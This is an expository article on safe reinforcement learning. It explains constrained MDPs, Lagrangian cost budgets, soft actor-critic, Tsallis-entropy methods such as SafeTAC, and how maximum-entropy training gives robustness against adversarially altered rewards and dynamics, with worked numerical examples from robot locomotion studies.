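# Safe reinforcement learning through maximum-entropy and adversarial methods

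## What safe reinforcement learning asks for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward over time. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, drones and network controllers. Outside a simulator, the agent's errors can break machines and hurt people. Safe reinforcement learning deals with that problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal as the highest performance that still satisfies safety constraints, both in training and in use. Two of the less obvious approaches are maximum-entropy methods, which reward the agent for keeping its behaviour random, and adversarial methods, which train it against an opponent.

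### A robot learning to walk

A legged robot can illustrate nearly all of the terms. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two humanoid robots to walk in simulation. Fifty times a second, the program reads the robot's joint angles and speeds and its body's acceleration, rotation and tilt. These readings stand in for the state, which is the robot's situation. The action is a set of target positions for the 12 leg joints. The program receives a reward after each action, which is positive for following the commanded acceleration and speed, with deductions for faults such as jerky movement, and minus 2 for a fall. An episode is one attempt and lasts at most 12 seconds, or 600 actions.

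A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives a probability to each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually discounted, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there by following its policy. A robot that has begun to topple is in a state of lower value than one standing upright, even though neither has lost any reward yet. Discounting matters for safety because it gives later falls less weight. With γ = 0.99 and fifty actions a second, a fall one second ahead counts for about 0.6 of an immediate one, and a fall ten seconds ahead for less than a hundredth.

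A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward function and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know P at the start and has to learn from the results of its actions.

Under this definition, a fall is the same kind of event as any other loss of reward. Standard algorithms optimise performance. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms do not guarantee safety during training or after deployment.

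### Three demands

People who ask for a "safe" walking robot may want few failures while it learns, few failures once it has learned, or safe behaviour in conditions it never met in training. Evidence that a robot meets one of these demands is little evidence that it meets the others.

The humanoids in *STRIDE* show the difference between safety during learning and safety afterward. Each robot learned to walk from about 13 minutes of collected experience and fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds until it could walk. In the successful runs, 99% of the falls came before that point, and the final policies completed every episode. Judged by the finished policy, this is an excellent result, at least in simulation. On a real humanoid, each of those falls would mean a reset and more wear on the hardware. Conversely, a robot that never lifts a foot might avoid falls during training,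 but it would learn nothing about walking.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, required the entire training process to satisfy the safety constraints. A separate recovery policy took control of their four-legged robot whenever it came close to falling, and the robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of hardware time. This result is not directly comparable with that of *STRIDE*, because four legs are steadier than two and the recovery system relied on an approximate model of the robot's physics. Faster learning also helps. Bohlinger and Peters cut falls by 81% with stiffer joint control and by exploiting the robot's left-right symmetry, neither of which is a safety method. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reports that real legged robots learned to walk on grass, forest trails and mattresses in about 20 minutes.

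Ordinary training often produces a fairly safe policy in the end. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tracked the safety violations of soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard deep-learning algorithm for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The running total levelled off as SAC converged, but SAC had no means of preventing violations during training. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls safety during training "safe learning" and safety of the final policy "safe execution", and requires both.

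The demand about changed conditions is harder to test because the possible changes are endless. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), SAC trained a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on flat ground in about two hours, and the robot then coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps that were not in its training. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) credits the entropy bonus for this. But in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) also trained a Minitaur with a form of SAC. They report that a policy trained on flat ground cannot walk on a soft mattress or on a doormat with crevices, so any protection from the entropy bonus did not extend to those surfaces.

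*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability of safe operation when a policy learns on a simplified model of a machine and then runs on the full system, where a lower-level controller has to carry out its commands. The bound depends on how well that controller tracks the commands, how far off it is at the start, and how much the commands vary.

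In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) distinguish two meanings of "robust": the return stays high when the environment changes, or the safety constraints still hold. For example, a walking robot carrying a heavy load might keep most of its average speed, and so a robust return, but still violate its safety constraints by falling now and then.

### Three ways to write safety down

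The simplest option is a penalty in the reward, such as the 2 points for a fall in *STRIDE*. However, the agent will still behave unsafely whenever doing so earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Suppose a robot has two gaits. Before penalties, the careful gait earns a return of 10 and falls in 2% of episodes, while the fast gait earns 13 and falls in 12%. With a penalty of 2 points per fall, the fast gait has the higher expected return, at 12.76 against 9.96. With a penalty of 100 points, the careful gait does, at 8 against 1. The better choice switches at 30 points, a threshold the designer could not work out without already knowing both gaits. Bista (2026) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that even a penalty of 100 for a collision fails if the agent expects enough reward elsewhere.

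Ha and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in simulation. With no safety penalty, SAC fell over 100 times during training. A well-chosen fixed weight on the penalty greatly reduced the falls, but a weight a hundred times larger led to poor reward. Finding a good weight takes many training runs, and a real robot would fall during each one.

A budget avoids the guess. The designer gives the agent a second signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events, and states how much of it is acceptable. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write R(π) for the expected return of policy π, C(π) for its expected cost, and d for the budget. The problem is then to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. The Lagrangian turns this into a problem without a side condition, by way of an adjustable price λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

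max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The term in brackets is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, this term is positive, and the minimisation can increase λ without bound, driving the whole expression to minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the cost limit.

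In practice, algorithms use the other order. They find the best policy for each λ, then raise λ when cost exceeds the budget and lower it when cost is below it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the two orders give the same answer under suitable conditions. For the two gaits, suppose the budget is 7 falls per 100 episodes, so d = 0.07. The fast gait then scores 13 − 0.05λ and the careful one 10 + 0.05λ. The higher of the two scores is lowest at λ = 30, where both equal 11.5. A robot that tosses a coin before each episode to pick its gait also has a return of 11.5, and it falls in exactly 7% of episodes. So λ settles at the break-even penalty that a designer would have had to guess, and the best policy under a budget may have to be random.

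A budget limits the average cost, so policies with very different chances of failure can meet the same budget. Suppose the cost counts time steps in which the robot's body tilts too far. Robot A has 50 such steps in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others. Robot B has one such step in every second episode. Both have an expected cost of 0.5 per episode, but the chance of any unsafe step in an episode is 1% for A and 50% for B. Mestres and colleagues stress that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure. However, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting that number to 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, though it may rule out other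 policies that meet the 1% limit.

The strictest option is a hard rule under which the agent must have zero probability of ever entering certain failure states. To obey it, the agent must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable. For example, a robot that has tipped past its balance point has not yet hit the ground, but no action can stop it from falling. A viable state is one from which the agent can still avoid failure forever, and Massiani and colleagues call the set of all viable states the viability kernel. The agent follows the hard rule by choosing, in each viable state, only actions that lead to another viable state.

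The same physical limit can be set as a budget or as a hard rule. Ha and colleagues limited the Minitaur's body to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll, but only on average at each time step. A hard rule would have applied these limits in every run. Kushwaha and colleagues say motor torque calls for a hard rule, because exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. They also note that hard rules are difficult to learn and that designers often enforce them from outside the policy.

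### Entropy, zero-sum games and the worst cases

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Policy entropy measures how random the choice of action is in a given state. With four actions, it is highest when all are equally likely, at ln 4 = 1.386. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.17, and a policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. State entropy applies the same formula to the states an agent visits and measures how evenly it spreads its time over them. A robot that twitches at random on one spot has high policy entropy but low state entropy.

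In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the robot braces left or right while an opponent pushes from one side. If the robot braces for the correct side, it scores 1 and the opponent loses 1; otherwise the scores are reversed. A robot that always braces left loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. One that braces at random, half the time each way, averages zero whatever the opponent does, and no other policy has a better worst case. Robustness researchers often set up training as a game like this, in which the adversary controls the disturbances and the agent maximises its return against the worst of them. The Lagrangian has the same form, with λ as the opponent.

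Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. It is a compromise between planning for the single worst case, which can make an agent very timid, and planning for the average, which can make it reckless. Robots A and B from the earlier example have equal expected costs, but over the worst 1% of episodes A averages 50 unsafe steps and B averages 1. Over the worst 10%, A averages 5 and B still averages 1. B is therefore safer by CVaR, although A was safer by the probability of any unsafe step. To choose between these measures, a designer has to decide whether frequent small lapses or rare long ones do more harm.

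### Four families of method

Entropy methods add a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the agent keeps using several workable actions instead of committing to one. Adversarial methods train the policy against an opponent that disturbs it or searches for situations where it behaves unsafely. Budget methods solve the CMDP, most often by adjusting λ while the policy learns. Shields intercept the policy's actions before they reach the motors and block or replace those that would lead to failure.

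## How the entropy term changes what an agent learns

Maximum-entropy RL adds its bonus for randomness at every step, in proportion to the policy entropy in the current state. The agent then maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ].

The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. With four actions and α = 0.5, choosing evenly among them earns a bonus of 0.5 × 1.386 = 0.69 per step, so it beats always choosing the same action if it loses less than 0.69 in reward per step. At α = 0 the bonus vanishes and the agent maximises the return alone. When α is very large, the best policy is close to a uniform choice.

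### The soft Bellman equation

The bonus also counts at later steps, so the agent gains by moving to states where it can afford to act at random. To keep track of this, let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s: the reward for that step plus all later rewards and bonuses. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α ln π(a | s)].

V(s) is the soft value of the state. The average of −ln π(a | s) is the policy entropy, so V(s) equals the average action value plus α times the entropy. Without the α term, these would be the standard Bellman equations, which define the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it.

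The best policy for given action values follows from a balancing argument. If Q − α ln π were higher for one action than for another, the agent could gain by shifting a little probability towards it. At the optimum the quantity must therefore be the same for all actions, which gives

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α),

V(s) = α ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α).

The agent gives equal probability to actions of equal value. For each α (the weight on the entropy term) by which one action's value exceeds another's, the agent's odds of choosing it over the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. No action has zero probability.

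### From taxi routes to robots

This formula began as a model of human behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used 100,000 miles of GPS records to infer the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They chose the highest-entropy distribution over routes among the many that fitted the drivers' observed mix of roads and turns, because any other would have added preferences that the data did not support. In that distribution, a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven for 53% of the trips held back for testing, compared with 43% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route.

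*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) handles settings where chance decides what follows an action by requiring each action to depend only on what the agent has already seen. The solution has the soft Bellman form. Replacing its soft maximum with an ordinary one gives value iteration, the classical way to compute an optimal policy. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) develops the principle for decisions, games and control.

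The taxi study inferred an unknown reward from known behaviour. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), by Haarnoja, Zhou, Abbeel and Levine, applied the same mathematics with neural networks to robot learning, where the reward is known and the robot must learn how to behave.

### One update of soft actor-critic

SAC trains an actor, which is the policy, and two critics, which estimate Q. For each motor, the actor outputs the centre and width of a bell curve. SAC draws a number from the curve and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1 to get the action. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, which in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* holds a million steps. After each new step, SAC draws 256 stored steps at random and learns from them. Because SAC reuses old experience, the robot has to take fewer steps and has fewer chances to fall.

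The critics learn first. For each stored step, SAC samples a fresh action a′ from the current policy at the next state and computes a target:

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α ln π(a′ | s′) ].

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the two critics estimate 20 and 22, ln π is −1 and α is 0.2. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × (20 + 0.2), or about 21. Training moves both critics towards this target by reducing their squared error. SAC uses the lower estimate because training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high only by mistake. The estimates in the target come from copies of the critics that move only 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update, which keeps the target from changing abruptly.

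Next, the actor reduces the loss

E[α ln π(a | s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a))],

which means raising the estimated value and the entropy together. SAC writes each action as a function of the curve's centre, its width and a random number. The slope of the critics then shows which way to move the centre and whether to widen or narrow the curve. The result is the bell curve that comes closest to exp(Q/α). But a bell curve has one peak. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, the actor will usually settle on one side, even though the ideal policy would use both.

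Finally, SAC adjusts the temperature α to keep the policy's average entropy at or above a target H̄ set by the designer, with α acting as a Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, such as −6 for a simulated runner with six motors. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. An even spread over an interval of width w has an entropy of ln w, so a target of −1 per motor allows about as much randomness as an even spread over 18% of a range from −1 to 1.

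Maximum-entropy RL is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, a problem that automatic tuning of α solved. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best ordinary policy unchanged, but in maximum-entropy RL it has the same effect as dividing α by ten. In the original experiments, the policy stayed nearly uniform when the reward scale was too small. When the scale was too large, the policy became almost deterministic early on and got stuck in poor behaviour.

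A fixed entropy target does not suit every task. In *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) note that SAC does badly when actions are discrete, as in Atari games, and propose changing the target during training. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses a target that falls over time. Researchers who add a cost budget to SAC use a second multiplier, λ, alongside α.

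### Effects during learning

The entropy term appears in the actor's loss, where it keeps the bell curve of actions from narrowing too early, and in the critics' target, where it raises the value of regions where the agent can keep acting at random. *Soft Actor-Critic* compared the algorithm with a deterministic variant that had fixed exploration noise and no entropy term, running each five times on a simulated humanoid. SAC performed similarly in every run, while the variant's results differed widely.

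An entropy bonus can help an agent learn even when exploration plays no part. The usual explanation is that an agent that tries more actions finds better ones, but *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) showed a benefit that this does not explain. The paper used a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. It calculated the direction of improvement exactly instead of estimating it from samples, so the results did not depend on what the agent happened to try. About 25% of random starting points led to the smaller reward without the bonus, compared with none when the agent had a bonus that shrank during training. In the original objective, a region of poor policies separated the two solutions, and the objective was almost flat around the worse one. The bonus created a path out of that flat region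 along which the objective increased.

The same researchers then directly varied the randomness of policies for simulated walking robots. For a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, training with more randomness gave final rewards two to eight times as high, and the best learning rate for the most random policies was ten times larger. The researchers switched the randomness off during evaluation, so the gain came from better learning, not from random behaviour in use. For a third robot, HalfCheetah, the final reward was about the same at every level of randomness, so a designer cannot assume that a new task will benefit.

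The entropy term can also fail to make an agent explore. In *A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Sung (2021) tested SAC in a four-room maze with no reward, where the best policy is to move at random everywhere. Over 30 runs, SAC at first visited more new places than a uniformly random policy, but it stopped finding any after 300,000 steps and ended up behind. The replay buffer held mostly places near the start, so the critics' value estimates included future entropy bonuses for those places before they did for distant ones. The actor then favoured actions that led back, which filled the buffer with more of the same places. When Han and Sung removed the entropy term from the critics' target but kept it in the actor's loss, the agent explored about as widely as the random policy.

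SAC's convergence proof does not rule this out, because it applies only to an exact version of the algorithm that has finitely many actions and uses a table instead of neural networks. Other methods reward state entropy directly.

### Effects on the finished policy

After training, the designer can have the agent keep sampling actions from its policy or always take the most likely one. *Soft Actor-Critic* used the mean of the policy's Gaussian distribution in its experiments, which generally gave a higher return than sampling.

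The entropy bonus can still affect the agent's choices when it always takes the mode of its policy. Suppose one route leads to a state with a single action worth 10, and another leads to a state with four actions worth 9 each. At α = 1, their soft values are 10 and 9 + ln 4 ≈ 10.39, so the agent takes the second route and gives up one point of return for more options. Below α = 0.72, it takes the first. The extra options may or may not make the agent safer, depending on what they are.

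An entropy bonus can also affect a policy after the designer removes it. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained policies to control two chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly: the Lorenz system, which has three variables, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular waves. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five starting temperatures, including zero, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. Training lasted one million steps for Lorenz and two million for the waves. The temperature fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies had the same objective for the rest.

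The researchers trained the policies on exact observations, then added noise of three strengths and measured how much performance fell, as a proportion of performance without noise. For Lorenz, a higher starting temperature gave more robust policies across the whole range. For the waves, robustness improved up to an intermediate temperature and then got worse, particularly at the highest setting. The paper plots these differences but doesn't give a number for their size.

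The more robust policies tended to have smaller network weights, which limit how sharply an action can change when an observation changes slightly. This plausibly explains their robustness, but the evidence is a correlation in two systems. The test also measured lost performance under noisy observations, not violations of a safety limit. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) found robustness to changes in the environment itself only at fairly large temperatures.

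### Why random actions are not safe actions

If a state has two actions, one worth 10 and the other, a mistake, worth 0, then at α = 1 the agent makes the mistake with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or 0.0000454. Over 1,000 visits, the chance of at least one mistake is 4.4%. A robot that acts fifty times a second could make that many choices in 20 seconds. At α = 5, the probability of the mistake rises to 11.9% on every visit.

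With two actions, keeping the chance of error to one in a million per visit requires a gap in value of about 13.8α. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) points out that additional bad actions increase the chance of error. If one action is worth 10 and 999 are worth 0, an agent with α = 1 has a 4.3% chance of choosing a bad one on each visit.

A larger penalty for failure widens the gap, but automatic tuning can cancel the effect. Suppose every state resembled the two-action example and the target entropy were 0.1. SAC would raise α until the mistake had a probability of about 2%. If the designer made the gap ten times larger, α would also grow tenfold, and the agent would still err on 2% of visits. Real tasks usually include states where many actions are harmless, and those states can supply most of the required entropy. But the target applies only to the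 average entropy across states, so it does not limit the risk in any particular state. After training, the agent can avoid these random mistakes by using the mode of its policy, but it still has to sample actions while it learns.

### Tsallis entropy and SafeTAC

The formula for entropy itself is the reason that bad actions keep some probability. Under the standard definition, due to Shannon, the first sliver of probability given to an unused action adds so much entropy for its size that it outweighs any finite loss in value. Tsallis entropy puts a limit on that gain. It is

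S_q = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1),

and it approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. For two actions and q above 1, the worse action gets exactly zero probability once the gap in value reaches αq/(q − 1). At q = 2 this cut-off is 2α, so the mistake in the example has zero probability at α = 1 and also at α = 5. At α = 10 it returns, with a probability of 25%.

*Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) proposed this kind of bonus for reinforcement learning, using q = 2. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to compute the resulting policy by scaling the action values by the temperature, subtracting a common amount from each, and replacing negative results with zero. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes q as controlling where a policy falls between using every action and nearly always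 taking the best one.

The policy assigns zero probability to some actions based on their estimated values, which are inaccurate early in training. If the critic overrates a dangerous action, the policy will still use it. If the critic underrates a good action, the agent may never try it and so never correct the error. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) reports that methods based on action values typically do worse with Tsallis than with Shannon entropy because they often explore too little.

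Kim, Heo and Oh (2022), in *SafeTAC*, combined Tsallis entropy with a limit on the CVaR of cost. They kept an entropy bonus because an agent concerned only with safety may freeze on the spot. They built the policy from a mixture of bell curves and restricted how far each update could move it, instead of using a Lagrange multiplier for cost. In simulation, three robots (Point, Car and Doggo) had to reach goals without entering hazardous areas, and a wheeled robot, Jackal, had to avoid obstacles. The researchers trained each method five times per task.

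The table gives total violations during training, in thousands, for SafeTAC, TRC and WCSAC. TRC has a CVaR limit and restricted updates similar to SafeTAC's, but no entropy bonus. WCSAC is a version of SAC that enforces a CVaR limit through a multiplier.

| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Jackal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTAC, q = 1.0 (Shannon) | 119 | 59 | 35 | 385 |
| SafeTAC, q = 1.2 | 116 | 61 | 30 | 223 |
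| SafeTAC, q = 1.4 | 131 | 80 | 25 | 247 |
| TRC | 83 | 65 | 45 | 201 |
| WCSAC | 77 | 33 | 10 | 96 |

Moving from Shannon entropy to q = 1.2 cut violations by 42% for Jackal but made little difference for Point and Car. At q = 1.4, Doggo improved further, while Point and Car did worse than with Shannon entropy. The best q therefore depends on the task, and finding it requires training runs that involve violations. WCSAC had the fewest violations everywhere but achieved little. On Point, its score (reward divided by violations plus one) was −0.2, compared with 10.4 for SafeTAC at q = 1.2.

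On a real Jackal robot, SafeTAC earned about twice as much reward as TRC (21.4 against 10.2) but had about twice as many violations (20.7 against 10.0). Neither crashed in ten episodes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy bonus can make a policy slightly more dangerous.

In theory, some actions get exactly zero probability, but their policy is a mixture of bell curves, which gives every action in the range some probability. Other parts of the design mattered more than q. On Point, changing q moved the score between 8.4 and 10.4, whereas replacing the restricted updates with a Lagrange multiplier lowered it from 10.1 to −0.15.

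## Why entropy protects against changed rewards and dynamics

An agent that divides its choices among several actions loses less when one of them yields less reward than it did in training. In maximum-entropy RL, the policy that maximises return plus the entropy bonus also has the highest return against an adversary that may alter the rewards within certain limits. Entropy also offers some protection when the dynamics change, so that the same action leads to a different state, but the guarantee is much weaker.

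### An adversary that alters the rewards

Take a single state with A possible actions. The agent commits to a policy π. The adversary knows the policy but not which action the agent will draw. It takes an amount Δ(a) away from the reward of each action a, or adds to the reward if Δ(a) is negative. Its changes have to satisfy

α ln [ (1/A) Σₐ exp(Δ(a)/α) ] ≤ ε.

The left side averages the cuts, giving extra weight to large ones, and ε is the adversary's budget. If ε = 0, the adversary must raise some rewards by at least as much in total as it cuts others.

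The adversary tries to maximise the agent's expected loss, Σ π(a)Δ(a). Jensen's inequality limits that loss: an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Hence

Σ π(a)Δ(a)/α + H(π) = Σ π(a) ln [ exp(Δ(a)/α) / π(a) ] ≤ ln Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ ε/α + ln A.

The loss is therefore at most ε + α(ln A − H(π)). The adversary reaches this limit with Δ(a) = α ln(A π(a)) + ε, which hits hardest the actions that the agent uses most. The agent is left with

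worst-case return = E[r] − ε + α(H(π) − ln A).

Neither ε nor α ln A depends on the policy, so any policy that maximises the maximum-entropy RL objective, E[r] + αH(π), also maximises the worst-case return. This is a case of convex duality, in which a penalty equals the optimal value of a second optimisation problem. Here, the penalty is for lack of entropy, and the second problem is the adversary's.

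*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form, with both a temperature and a budget. In a task with many states, the entropy and the limit on the adversary are both averages over the states the policy visits. The adversary can therefore make large changes in a few states if it changes the others very little.

### A choice between two actions

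If the two rewards are 2 and 1, with α = 1 and ε = 0, the maximum-entropy policy takes the better action with probability 0.731.

| Policy | Return with the original rewards | Entropy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2.00 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Maximum-entropy (0.731, 0.269) | 1.73 | 0.582 | 1.62 |
| Coin toss | 1.50 | 0.693 | 1.50 |

Against the maximum-entropy policy, the adversary cuts the better reward by 0.38 and raises the other by 0.62. Both actions are then worth 1.62, so the agent can't gain by changing its probabilities. (The table of worst-case rewards in Ashlag and colleagues' paper omits the α ln A term that their formula for the return includes. With the term restored, the two agree.)

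An agent that always takes the better action is easier to exploit. The adversary can raise the reward of the unused action without limit, because the agent never collects it, and this lets the adversary cut the reward that the agent does collect by almost ln 2 = 0.69. The adversary can't reduce the return of an agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability, but that return is only 1.5. Compared with always taking the better action, the maximum-entropy policy earns 0.27 less if nothing changes and 0.31 more in the worst case.

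The guarantee applies only to the random policy. If a designer switches to the policy's mode after training, the worst case falls from 1.62 (second row of the table) to 1.31 (first row). The robustness that Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found after the temperature had dropped to zero must therefore have another cause, such as the smaller network weights they observed.

### Does the guarantee cover the original reward?

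Eysenbach and Levine proved a version of this duality in which the worst-case return equals the return plus the entropy bonus. In the notation above, this means setting ε = −α ln A. With a budget that far below zero, the adversary can only raise rewards. In the example, its worst choice makes both actions worth 2.31, and the original rewards of 2 and 1 are not in the robust set. Eysenbach and Levine therefore state that maximum-entropy RL is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on. They also found, to their surprise, that raising the temperature shrinks the robust set.

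Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, dispute both conclusions. They measure the policy against a uniform one, which restores the ln A term. The original reward then lies inside the robust set, and the set grows with the temperature. Both accounts describe the same trained policy but disagree about which robustness guarantee it has. The version with ε = 0 is more useful to a designer because it covers cuts in reward as well as increases.

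The temperature α sets how large those cuts can be. With two actions and ε = 0, the adversary can cut a single reward by at most 0.07 at α = 0.1 and 6.9 at α = 10. It can never cut both rewards at once. If every action in a state becomes worse by the same amount, the agent loses that amount under any policy, so entropy doesn't help.

Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. They compared SAC with a standard method and with one that trains against the worst reward at each update. SAC and the standard method both earned high ordinary returns, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward. This is weak evidence, because their worst-case reward is r − ln π. The expected total of that reward is the return plus the entropy, which is very close to SAC's own training objective.

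Conversely, they proved that for any collection of possible rewards, maximum-entropy training on some single reward gives a policy with the best worst case over the whole collection. Finding that reward exactly is as hard as solving the original problem, so they tried an approximate search on ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. The resulting policies reached 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniformly random policy and 56% for a policy that assumed the lowest possible reward for each action.

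### From changed rewards to changed dynamics

For a robot, changed dynamics may mean a worn joint, a heavier load or a slippery floor. Eysenbach and Levine turn this problem into one about changed rewards. Their argument assumes episodes of T steps, positive rewards, no discounting and α = 1.

Suppose the adversary replaces the training dynamics P with P̃. The return under P̃ is the return under P with each episode weighted by how much more or less likely it has become. This weight is a product of ratios P̃/P, one per step, and taking its logarithm turns it into a sum. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the new return is at least the average of that sum plus the average logarithm of the old return. Each step contributes a term ln(P̃/P), which acts like a change in that step's reward. The duality from the previous case then limits how much the adversary can lower the return, with the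 action and the next state together taking the place of the action alone.

The result is a lower bound:

worst-case return ≥ T exp(J − ε),

where J is the maximum-entropy objective for a different, "pessimistic" reward:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a).

The logarithm in the pessimistic reward penalizes steps with very low reward. Over ten steps, a policy that earns 1 every time and a policy that alternates between 1.9 and 0.1 both have a return of 10. Ignoring entropy, the pessimistic reward scores the second policy about the same as one that earns 0.44 every time, for a return of 4.4. The other term is the entropy of the next state, which rewards the agent for going where the outcome of its actions is already uncertain. Eysenbach and Levine reason that an adversary should find such behaviour harder to exploit. However, this term would also reward a walking robot for stepping onto slippery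 ground.

The budget ε limits the average over training episodes of

Σₜ ln Σ_{a, s′} P(s′ | sₜ, a) / P̃(s′ | sₜ, a).

This measure is large when the new dynamics make a previously likely outcome rare. Since J includes the policy entropy, each extra unit of entropy over an episode allows one more unit of budget at the same guaranteed return, so the robust set grows with the entropy. Eysenbach and Levine show that their set is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, and suggest that the entropy target in SAC therefore sets its minimum size.

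Their theorem as printed leaves out the −ε term that Ashlag and colleagues include in a similar bound for state entropy. Without it, the bound can be wrong. Suppose an episode lasts one step, the reward is always 1, the two actions are equally likely, and there is only one possible next state. The printed formula gives a lower bound of 2, but the return is 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus. Unchanged dynamics already use ln 2 of the budget in this example, and setting ε to ln 2 gives the correct lower bound of 1.

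### A guarantee about a different reward

The bound applies to the reward r only if the agent trains on r̄. To get a walking speed that holds up under changed dynamics, for example, one would have to train the agent on the logarithm of that speed plus the dynamics entropy.

Ordinary training on a reward R also comes with a guarantee, but for a different reward, r, that few people would choose. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, solving the formula for r shows that it is proportional to exp(T × R). In an episode of 100 steps, if one step's reward is 0.1 higher than another's under R, it is about 22,000 times as large under r. The theorem therefore provides little information about how much of R itself the agent would keep.

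### Experiments with changed environments

The practical evidence is better than the guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents in simulation on the tasks' ordinary rewards, then changed the environment. In one task, a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal, and the change was a row of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, placed about halfway along the puck's usual path. The maximum-entropy agent, trained with α = 0.01, had learned many routes and often got the puck around the blocks. An agent trained with the same code but α = 0.00001 used a single route and almost always hit them. The maximum-entropy agent also coped better in a second task, where a robot arm presses a button, when the button appeared in a different place.

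They then left out the blocks and moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. Agents trained at several temperatures all did well when the puck was not moved, but only the one trained at the highest temperature still did well when it was moved far. Performance in the training environment alone would have given no reason to prefer that agent.

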